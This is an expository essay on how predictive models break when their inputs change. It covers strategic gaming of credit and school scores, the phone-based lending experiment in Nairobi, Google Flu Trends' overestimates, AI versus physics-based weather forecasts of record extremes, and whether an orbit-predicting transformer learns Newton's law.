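In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by playing strange, seemingly foolish moves, even after giving the program nine extra stones. The 凤凰网 news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) does not name the versions or include game records, so it does not show whether the newest KataGo networks are vulnerable. Ke also said that the method would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017. This is plausible because similar programs share the weakness, but nobody tried it in that match.

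## Inputs that people and platforms change: phone-based scores in Kenya and Google Flu Trends

The opponents that beat KataGo had trained to make it fail. People who apply for a loan or a school place usually aren't trying to make a predictor fail, but they may change their behaviour once they learn what raises their score. The patterns the predictor learned may then no longer hold.

Economists argued about this problem long before machine learning was common. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas criticised the use of statistical models to compare government policies. One of his examples was the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data in which higher inflation went with lower unemployment and higher output. The leading models implied that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation.

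Lucas explained the pattern with a model in which businesses produce more when their own product's price rises relative to other prices. They cannot immediately tell whether all prices are rising, so unexpected inflation leads them to produce more:

$$\text{output above trend} = k \times (\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

Suppose k is 0.5 and businesses have long expected inflation of 2%. In data from those years, inflation of 6% goes with output 2% above trend. If the government then keeps inflation at 6%, businesses come to expect it, and output returns to trend. The line economists fitted was right about the past, but it depended on businesses expecting 2% inflation, and the new policy changed that expectation.

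In this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, Lucas praised such models' short-term forecasts but argued that their success was no evidence about the effects of a new policy. Economic theory had suggested the form of many of the models' equations, so even a partly explanatory model can mispredict a new policy's effects if the numbers fitted inside it depend on the policy. Lucas thought that economists could predict people's responses only when a policy followed a rule that people knew and understood.

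### Scores that people can change

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the same problem as a game with two players. The first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The second sees the rule and can change the inputs, at a cost. In the paper's example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, which is strongly correlated with success at school. Parents who know the rule can fill an attic with unread books.

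Suppose a place at a school is worth $1,000 to every family, a book costs $10, and the school wants children whose families already own at least 150 books. If the school requires 150 books, a family with 51 will buy the other 99 for $990. If it requires 249, a family with 150 will still buy 99, but a family with 149 would have to spend $1,000 and would gain nothing. The higher requirement gets the school the children it wanted, although some families waste up to $990. It works only if every family faces the same costs.

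Costs also matter when a score rises gradually. Suppose a score pays b for each unit of some feature, and changing the feature by m units costs the applicant (c/2)m². The applicant's gain is bm − (c/2)m², which is largest when

$$m = \frac{b}{c}$$

The table shows two applicants whose score pays 2 per unit. Before anyone knew the rule, the feature predicted the outcome perfectly.

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
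|---|---|---|
| Feature before the rule | 30 | 20 |
| Cost of change, c | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Change in the feature, b/c | 4 | 20 |
| Score after the change | 68 | 80 |
| Outcome if the feature is only correlated with it | 60 | 40 |
| Outcome if each unit of the feature adds 2 to it | 68 | 80 |

If the feature is only a correlate, B now outranks A despite having a worse outcome. If the feature is a cause, B's outcome really has improved and the score is still accurate. Many features fall in between. If each unit raises the outcome by a, then

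$$\text{score} - \text{outcome} = \frac{(b-a)\,b}{c}$$

If everyone has the same c, this error is the same for everyone, so the scorer can subtract it and the ranking doesn't change. The score becomes less accurate when some people can change the feature more easily than others. Even if the feature is causal, the score stays accurate only if people change the thing itself and not just the record of it, for instance by studying instead of buying a false certificate.

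Changes in behaviour can even make a score more accurate. If the people a lender wants are also those who can change a feature most easily, the change helps the lender identify them.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, as with the books. They tested it on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using assumed costs for the spammers, and it beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming. For general costs, they proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to finding a local optimum, a rule that no small adjustment would improve. These are worst-case results, and simple rules with a few inputs can be much easier to handle.

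### Paying people to use their phones differently

Lenders in Kenya and elsewhere offer small loans through apps that calculate a credit score from how applicants use their phones. Applicants can manipulate this score by changing their behavior. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a 2015 news report about a fraudster who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

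Companies usually respond by keeping the rule secret and retraining it from time to time. Björkegren and colleagues show with a simulation how retraining can fail. The most predictive of three features was also the easiest to change, and half the people could change their behaviour ten times as easily as the rest. An ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on the original data, but 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining on the new data moved the weight to other features and reduced the error to 1,491. People then stopped changing the first feature, so the next retraining put the weight back and the error rose to 4,215. The rule kept switching and never settled. A rule that anticipated people's responses had an error of 6.86. Björkegren and colleagues chose the numbers to make the problem severe, so the results don't show what usually happens.

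They then ran a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number and timing of calls and texts, but not what they said or wrote. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead.

In some weeks the reward did not depend on phone use, while in others the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent in the evening. The researchers varied these payments at random to measure how easily people could change each behaviour. According to their earlier paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), each extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week. Since m = b/c, the cost c is about 1/25, or 0.04. A cent for each different person called during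 working hours raised the number of people called by only about 0.5.

The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, dated August 2026, lists how hard more than 60 behaviours are to change. Texts were the easiest, and the number of calls received was more than twice as hard to change as the number of calls made. People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, and such differences make a score less accurate. In the 2020 analysis, someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

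In the final stage, the app made participants offers, such as up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and could move sliders to find out how different behaviour would change their payment.

The researchers compared two kinds of formula, each limited to three behaviours. The ordinary one came from LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops less useful inputs. The adjusted one used the measured costs to minimise the expected error after people had responded. The table, from the 2020 paper, shows both formulas for income in US cents per action.

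| Behaviour | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule | Cost of change, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 | +0.542 | 0.591 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 | 0.035 |
| Texts received | +0.065 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Evening texts | 0 | −0.121 | 0.058 |

The adjusted rule kept most of the weight on calls but greatly reduced the weight on texts sent. By the formula m = b/c, a typical person would send about 11 fewer texts a week under the ordinary rule's penalty and about 3 fewer under the adjusted rule's. When a behaviour is only correlated with the outcome, halving its weight cuts the distortion, b²/c, to a quarter, but the rule then uses less of the information in that behaviour.

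People who did not see the formula made about 7 fewer calls a week and sent 14 more texts. Both changes lowered their predicted income, so they seem to have guessed wrong about how high earners use their phones. Those who saw the formula made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. All four estimates have margins of error that include zero, so they are weak evidence about how people responded to the income offer.

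The evidence on accuracy is stronger because it combines the offers for income, intelligence (measured by a puzzle test) and overall phone activity. The table shows the root mean squared error in the weekly payment, a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight.

| | Ordinary rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formula kept secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

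Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. The adjusted rule's error when disclosed was only 8% higher than the ordinary rule's error when secret. In the 2025 analysis, the two increases are 23% and 9.3%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on the second figure.

This is good evidence that anticipating people's responses can help, but it may not explain the whole benefit. The adjusted rule was $0.62 better after the formula was disclosed, but it was already $0.20 better when the formula was secret. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that its smaller weights may have made it less sensitive to noise in the training data.

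Neither rule predicted income well. A regression on 12 phone behaviours explained only about 2% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. The rewards were small and lasted only a week at a time. People who depended on such a score for years might find easier ways to change it. The researchers tried to allow for this by using focus groups to find effective tricks and discussing them with participants.

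Few lenders could run an experiment like this, so the researchers also looked for cheaper ways to estimate the costs. In the 2020 paper, they asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by these predictions were too low, but their correlation with the measured costs was 0.75. The 2026 appendix reports a survey that asked hypothetical questions instead. The researchers' model predicts that an income rule based on the survey would have an error of $3.64 once disclosed, compared with $3.88 for the ordinary rule and $3.59 for a rule based on the experiment. They did not test the survey-based rule on participants.

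The adjusted rule contains an explanatory model of how people respond to payments, but not of what makes them rich or poor. It assumes that changing the behaviours does not change the outcome, which is plausible for texts and income but would be wrong for a score that rewarded education.

### Rewarding real improvement

A school or employer may want people to respond to its rule, provided they get better at what the rule is meant to measure. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines a response as improvement if it raises the true outcome on average, and as gaming if it raises only the prediction.

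Their example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and edit. Contributing may make people better programmers, or better programmers may contribute more. The data could look the same either way, but rewarding contributions creates better programmers only if the first explanation is true.

Miller and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. They consider a method that, for any such problem, either produces a rule that leads to improvement or correctly reports that none exists. Such a method could also be used to work out which way causes run. To test whether contributions cause skill, one would make skill the outcome and specify that people can change only their contributions. If the method finds a rule that improves skill, contributions cause skill; if it finds none, skill causes contributions. Repeating this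 test for every pair of directly linked quantities would reveal the direction of every link. Observational data alone generally cannot reveal these directions, so the method must get causal knowledge from another source, such as experiments.

The theorem assumes that whenever one quantity causes another, some change to the first would raise the average of the second. This holds in many common models but not all. If contributing helped half of programmers and harmed the other half equally, it would affect individuals without changing the average. A designer could also happen to reward improvement in one case without understanding the causes.

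A rule can encourage improvement even when its inputs do not cause the outcome. An exam mark is an effect of knowledge, but rewarding high marks still leads students to learn if studying is easier than cheating. The designer therefore needs to know both what causes the outcome and what people find easy to change. The Kenyan experiment measured only what people find easy to change, which was enough because it aimed to predict income, not to raise it.

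Predictions can also change outcomes when nobody is trying to influence a score. If a bank charges more interest to people it expects to default, the higher payments may make them more likely to default. Perdomo and colleagues formalized this as performative prediction in 2020. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), they call a predictor stable if its predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them. Suppose a predicted risk of p leads to an actual risk of 5% + p/2. Predicting 5% leads to a risk of 7.5%, retraining to predict 7.5% leads to 8.75%, and further retraining approaches a stable 10%. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that putting a predictor into use is an intervention in Pearl's sense. A stable predictor may still be a poor one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social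 Events* (2025) finds that predictions can match the outcomes they produce on average and still have the largest possible error. For example, if the actual probability always became whatever was predicted, a prediction of 50% would be no better than a coin toss, while predictions of 0% or 100% would always be right.

### Google Flu Trends

A company can also change a predictor's inputs by accident, as probably happened to Google Flu Trends. The service used Google searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually publishes the official figures about two weeks late, while search data is available immediately.

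The developers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official data points to find the terms that matched best. With so many candidates, some irrelevant terms were bound to match, just as irrelevant features can happen to fit every label in a small dataset. Flu also peaks in winter, so anything else that peaks in winter will track it. The developers noticed and removed searches about high-school basketball, but this kind of check would not remove irrelevant terms that looked relevant. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual winter pattern.

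Google updated the model later that year and then made few changes until October 2013. In the 2011–12 flu season its estimates were more than 50% too high, and in early 2013 they were more than double the official figures. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the model overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks.

A common explanation was that alarming news stories had led healthy people to search for flu information. Such searches may have contributed to the overestimates in early 2013, but they do not easily explain two years of overestimates, and the model had handled earlier flu scares.

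Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it had begun showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Suppose 2,000 of every million searches are for flu remedies when flu accounts for 2% of doctor visits. If new suggestions raise the number to 3,000, a model that uses the old ratio will estimate 3%, even though no more people are ill.

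These changes could have encouraged searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold, and both kinds of search closely tracked the model's errors. This evidence is indirect because Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so outsiders could not test whether the changes had made those terms more common. The February 2012 change also came too late to have started the overestimates.

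A simple statistical model that used the time of year and CDC data from earlier weeks had an average error 36% lower than that of Google Flu Trends, which used current searches. Even CDC figures that were three weeks old gave better estimates than Google Flu Trends. The simple model did better because it used direct measurements of the quantity it was predicting. Like Google Flu Trends, it had no account of how flu spreads, so the comparison does not favour explanatory models.

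The searches did contain useful information. A third model combined Google's estimates with earlier CDC figures and corrected for Google's recent errors, which tended to persist from week to week. Its average error was 52% lower than that of Google Flu Trends and 25% lower than that of the model without searches. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), who had criticised Google Flu Trends, stress in *Twitter: Big Data Opportunities—Response* that its problems are not inherent to research with big data.

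Frequent correction was a good solution here because people searching for flu remedies had no reason to react to it. Under the simulated scoring rule, each retraining changed what people gained from their behaviour, so they changed their behaviour again. Flu estimates could have the same problem if someone stood to profit from them, for example a company that sold flu remedies and paid for fake searches. Political campaigns and businesses have similarly manipulated Twitter's trending topics to promote their candidates and products because they knew journalists were watching.

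## Weather forecasts: learned models against physical equations

The models that beat Google Flu Trends were also statistical. Weather forecasting allows a more direct comparison with an explanatory model, because physicists know the equations that govern the atmosphere and forecasting centres solve them every day. Neural networks trained on past weather now compete with the forecasts from those equations.

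A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the current temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a three-dimensional grid. Weather stations, balloons, ships and satellites rarely take measurements exactly at those points, so forecasting centres fill in the grid using data assimilation. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes this as a search for a state that fits both the new observations and a short forecast based on earlier ones. A supercomputer then applies the physical equations to that state step by step. The usual benchmark is HRES, a single high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its grid points are about 9 km apart on 137 vertical levels, and it runs up to 10 days ahead.

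A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network. Google's GraphCast, for example, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as input for the next. Such models can produce a forecast in minutes on one computer.

GraphCast has no physical laws written into it, but it learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining historical observations with an earlier version of its physical model. Most learned models also start each forecast from an estimate of current weather that combines observations with a physical model's output. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the first models to work directly from observations are only now emerging. The comparison between learned and physical models is therefore mostly about how to predict future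 weather from a given starting state.

### Better on average, worse on records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested whether learned models can forecast weather beyond the range of their training data. For each land grid point outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any later value beyond these limits counted as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These came from far fewer separate events, because one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

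The researchers compared HRES with GraphCast and two other learned models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over the whole year, the learned models mostly predicted temperature and wind more accurately than HRES. But HRES predicted record-breaking heat, cold and wind more accurately at almost every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it predicts). Its advantage was largest in the first few days.

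The learned models made hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather broke the record. For cold records, HRES's error hardly changed with this margin, and it tended to underestimate the largest heat and wind records only slightly. The learned models also forecast too few records.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models interpolate between past weather patterns and behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data for each place. The physical equations have no such cap. The researchers recommend that forecasting centres keep running physical models alongside learned ones.

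Judging forecasts only on days that turned out extreme favours forecasters who predict extremes too often, because their false alarms fall on other days and go uncounted. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To check for it, Zhang and colleagues also selected cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate, and it had a better balance between catching records and avoiding false alarms.

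### Why the best average forecast understates extremes

Critics reply that even a perfect forecast of the kind these learned models make would understate records. The atmosphere is chaotic, so today's measurements are compatible with many different states next week. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of those possible outcomes. If x is the information available today, Y the coming temperature and u the record, then

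$$\mu = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\mu - Y \mid x,\; Y > u] < 0$$

whenever some possible outcomes exceed u and others do not. The forecast μ is correct on average over all the outcomes. Leaving out the lower ones raises the average of the rest, so μ is too low for them. *Beyond the record*, by Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), gives this derivation and adds that raising u further can only widen the gap or leave it the same.

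Suppose the record is 38.5 °C, and a forecaster has identical information on 100 different days. The temperature reaches 36 °C on 10 of them, 37 °C on 20, 38 °C on 40, 39 °C on 20 and 40 °C on 10. Forecasting 38 °C every day gives the smallest squared error. That forecast is too low by 1.3 °C on average on the 30 days that break the record, and by 2 °C on the 10 days that break it by more than a degree. The error therefore grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecast has no upper limit.

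The table compares this forecast with three others. The last column gives the Brier score, the mean squared error of the forecast probability of a record. A forecast of a single temperature counts as a probability of 0 or 1.

| Forecast | Squared error, all days | Squared error, record days | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 °C every day | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| 40 °C every day | 5.2 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
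| One of the 100 outcomes, picked at random | 2.4 | 3.2 | 0.42 |
| "30% chance of a record" | – | – | 0.21 |

The forecaster's dilemma is that always predicting 40 °C looks best on record days alone, even though it is the worst forecast overall. Forecasters get the best Brier score by reporting their honest probabilities, so the critics want to judge probabilities over all days.

But their argument doesn't explain why HRES did better than the learned models on the record days. HRES is a single run of a physical model, so it resembles the example's random pick more than the average. With the same information as a learned model, it should have done worse. Averaging can explain why the learned models' underestimates grew with the margin, but HRES must have had some other advantage. It may have had better information about those days, tended towards extreme values, or resembled the data that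 served as the truth. Wessel and colleagues found that on heat records in 2022, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's other physical runs more than 80% of the time. A run picked at random from a symmetrical set would be warmer than the average about half the time.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, published in June 2026, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) tested how much information each forecast contains about extremes. They looked at the weather that followed high and low forecasts from each model at each place, and used it to turn every forecast into a set of probabilities. If 39 °C often follows a forecast of 36 °C, for instance, that forecast becomes a warning. They then scored the probabilities beyond a threshold u on all days, including those without a record:

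$$\int_u^\infty \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z. The other term is 1 if the actual value y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The score therefore penalises both missed extremes and false alarms.

GraphCast beat HRES at every lead time on record values of temperature, wind, pressure and rainfall. This is good evidence that its forecasts rise and fall with the extremes, even when they are too mild. It is weaker evidence that the forecasts are usable, because the researchers fitted the probabilities to the same year they scored. When the fitting method learns from earlier years, it assigns zero probability to a new record because it can only reuse values that have already occurred.

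Biegert and colleagues also report a follow-up on records in 2022, with Zhang as a co-author, in which HRES and three learned models had the same starting data and reference. HRES did best when the researchers scored only the record days. When they converted the forecasts to probabilities and scored all days, it still did best at short lead times but not consistently at longer ones. So HRES probably has better information about records at short lead times.

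### Which data count as the truth

No instrument measures the temperature at every grid point, so researchers have to choose a reference to represent the truth. Following standard practice, Zhang and colleagues measured the learned models' errors against ERA5, the data those models were trained on, and HRES's errors against ECMWF's operational analysis, the assimilated state from which HRES starts.

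Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) of forecasts made two days ahead for records set in ERA5 in 2020, in degrees for heat and metres per second for wind.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against operational analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against operational analysis |
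|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For the same forecasts of the same heat events, HRES is the worst of the four models when scored against ERA5 and the best when scored against the operational analysis. Scoring each model against its own reference gives errors of 0.87 for HRES and 1.42 for GraphCast, which makes the physical model look clearly better. The ranking for cold records also reverses when the reference changes. For wind, HRES has the smallest error with either reference, so the evidence that it has an advantage on observed wind records is stronger.

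The choice of reference does not fully explain HRES's better performance. Zhang and colleagues also compared all the models against the operational analysis, and HRES again performed best. The version of GraphCast in that test had received extra training on operational analyses from 2016 to 2021, which should have helped it because that period included the test year.

### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

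Forecasting centres estimate probabilities by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each follow a different possible course. ECMWF runs its physical model 50 times with small variations. If 15 of the runs exceed a record, the forecast probability of breaking it is 30%. Newer learned models also produce ensembles. GenCast generates each forecast by gradually removing noise, as image generators do, while WeatherNext 2 is trained on a score that rewards accurate probabilities. Zhang and colleagues expected such models to have similar trouble with records, because the models learn from the same history.

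Two studies from October 2026 found otherwise, at least for temperature. Wessel and colleagues tested forecasts of heat over land in 2022, again defining records against data from 1979 to 2017. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than any member of the physical ensemble had forecast. The range was 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for an operational version of GenCast. During the July heatwave, London was hotter than all 50 physical runs had forecast only 12 hours earlier.

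But a simple statistical correction, based on the physical ensemble's errors in 2018 and 2019, greatly reduced the share of records that exceeded every member's forecast, to between 9% and 16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. Most of the misses therefore came from correctable faults, mainly that the runs were too cool and too similar to one another, rather than from a limit on what the equations can represent.

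The corrected ensemble still forecast records too often, so the learned models kept scoring better on measures that penalize false alarms. For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the uncorrected ensemble's Brier score by 24%, GenCast by 21% and the corrected ensemble by 14%.

These figures use the operational analysis as the reference. The results were mixed with ERA5, and the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. ERA5 had 622,799 records in 2022 and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Because of this disagreement, Wessel and colleagues also used 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles missed 50% to 52% of the station records, meaning that the record was hotter than every member's forecast, and the physical ensemble missed 62% to 63%. This supports the learned models' lead.

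Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, using the records from 1979 to 2021 as thresholds. They also tested higher thresholds beyond those records, measured in standard deviations of each month's extreme from year to year. In forecasts two days ahead, the learned models scored 18% to 34% better than the physical ensemble at the heat record, and 55% to 62% better at two standard deviations beyond it.

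Only 28 readings in the year were that far beyond a heat record, and on those WeatherNext 2 scored 18% worse than the physical ensemble. Most of the learned models' growing advantage came from cases in which no such extreme occurred. The physical ensemble had given these extremes about eight times as much probability as their frequency justified, so the learned models gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Wessel and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the same ensemble forecast heat records too rarely. The studies used different references, grids and thresholds, any of which might explain the disagreement.

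The results for cold are better evidence that learned models can forecast beyond local records. On the 203 readings at least two standard deviations below a cold record, WeatherNext 2's average penalty was 0.38, about half the physical ensemble's 0.74.

Three of the four learned models forecast record-level winds better than the physical ensemble. Their advantage shrank for more extreme winds and longer lead times, and two of the three scored about 5% worse than the ensemble for winds two standard deviations beyond the record, forecast ten days ahead. The fourth model, a reduced version of GenCast, did worse than the ensemble on wind throughout.

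### Training without the strongest storms

These tests can't show whether a model extrapolated or had seen similar weather in another place. To find out, researchers have to control what goes into the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with the learned model FourCastNet. They removed every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals, which roughly meant all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5. These moments made up a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained another version after removing a random quarter of the data but keeping all the strong storms.

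Both versions were then tested on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hPa. The comparison version forecast their development fairly well, but in forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones, the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

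This is the best evidence of a failure to extrapolate. Both versions had the same design and training method, so averaging over possible outcomes cannot explain the difference between them. Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem, because the two versions were about equally good at predicting everyday weather and the storms' tracks.

The failure was much smaller when the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean region. Versions trained without strong storms in the western Pacific or the North Atlantic still forecast that storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa, apparently because they had learned from strong cyclones in other oceans. Many storms outside the tropics had equally low pressure, but they did not help in the same way, probably because different processes drive them.

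Something similar may explain why GraphCast predicted Dubai's 2024 rain well even though it had no precedent there. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Zhang and colleagues study this case and suggest that such forecasts are possible when the weather resembles past extremes in other regions.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts obeyed a basic physical relation. In a real cyclone, the force from the pressure difference roughly balances the forces due to the Earth's rotation and the wind's curved path. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke this balance, even in the version of the model trained on all the storms. That version still predicted the pressure fairly well, much as learned models of orbits can predict positions without recovering the law of gravity. So the broken balance alone does not explain why the version trained without some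 of the storms failed.

FourCastNet is an early model that makes single forecasts, and newer models forecast cyclones better. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated learned ensembles on 178 cyclones. The method behind WeatherNext 2 predicted storm location better than ECMWF's physical ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, but it underestimated peak winds.

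One reason may be that ERA5 itself understates the strongest winds in cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents a version of WeatherNext that was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database. This version predicted cyclone intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physical model with a much finer grid. This suggests that better data can correct at least some of the weakness without added equations.

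### Altered starting data

Learned weather models can also be vulnerable to manipulation. Imgrund and colleagues found that small changes to GenCast's starting data could make it forecast false extreme weather or miss a real storm. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, also changed a learned model's forecasts substantially with small alterations. Imgrund and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the whole model and could alter the assimilated data directly, so it is uncertain whether false measurements would have the same effect after assimilation, which weighs them against other observations and an earlier forecast.

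A slightly different atmosphere really can produce different weather a week later, whereas a slightly altered photograph of a cat that fools an image classifier still shows a cat. Hakim and Agrawal (2026) use this sensitivity as a research tool in *Gray Swan Factory*. They made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and their weather model produced a storm that turned west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Such a forecast may be a realistic alternative or a model error. Running the same altered conditions through a physical model would help to tell which.

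### Local records and unprecedented weather

In July 2022 the United Kingdom reached 40 °C for the first time, but southern Europe had often been that hot, so a global model's training data may already cover the conditions of a local record. The temperature results are good evidence that learned models can forecast beyond a place's own history without explicit equations. They don't show that the models can forecast conditions that have never occurred anywhere, and the cyclone experiment is evidence that at least one model could not. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out such a limit. Repeating the cyclone experiment with a newer ensemble model would test for this limit more directly than another year of local records.

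Both October studies also rely on a single year, 2022. The Pacific was then in its third consecutive year of La Niña, which cools the ocean along the equator, and there were few heat records near the equator. Neither study tested rain, and readings taken twice a day on a coarse grid mostly miss short gusts of wind. Temperature varies more smoothly in space and time, so success with heat may not extend to rain or gusts. ECMWF has also given its physical ensemble a finer grid since then, which may have changed the comparison.

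A warming climate will bring more weather that has no precedent anywhere, and forecasts for 2022 cannot show how well today's learned models would predict it. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes from physical climate models to the training data. The learned models would then depend on physical equations for examples of weather that has not happened yet.

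## Orbits and drug binding predicted without the physics

Learned weather forecasts can break the physical balance between wind and pressure near a cyclone's centre and still predict the pressure fairly well. So a model may work in use without having learned a physical law, and showing that it lacks the law takes separate evidence from showing that it fails in use. Planetary orbits are a good test of whether a model has learned the law, because physicists know exactly what it should have learned.

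In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance r between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Newton's law also gives quantities that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as how strongly the Sun pulls on each planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that predicts orbits well has also learned Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. In new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. At 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming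 that the planet had not moved.

### What an inductive bias probe measures

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some answers over others when the data leave several possible. Suppose the force on a planet is 36 units at a distance of 1, and nobody has measured it at any other distance. A learner that uses Newton's law expects 9 units at a distance of 2 and 4 units at a distance of 3, but one that can only continue an ellipse has no reason to prefer those numbers to, say, 18 and 12.

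In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future motion depends only on the system's current state, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each containing 100 points from orbits, with each point paired with a number calculated from the state. They fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' predictions on other orbits. A network that relied on the state would give similar predictions for similar states and usually different ones for different states. This network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

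The probe is simpler for the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the discs. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. If m̂(x) is a fine-tuned network's yes-or-no answer after a sequence of moves x, the probe measures

$$P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \text{same board}\big) \quad\text{and}\quad P\big(\hat m(x)\neq\hat m(x') \mid \text{different boards}\big)$$

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on lists of moves scored 0.70 and 0.62, although the move it rated most likely was legal 99.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, the boards it got wrong often allowed the same legal moves as the correct ones. The network seems to have recovered only as much of the board as it needed to find a legal move.

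But a network with a low score can still be useful for new tasks. A transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84 without any training on Othello moves, and training on them improved neither score. The training did raise its accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%. Across all the networks, though, better probe scores tended to go with better results on new tasks, with correlations ranging from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task.

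### Five formulas for gravity

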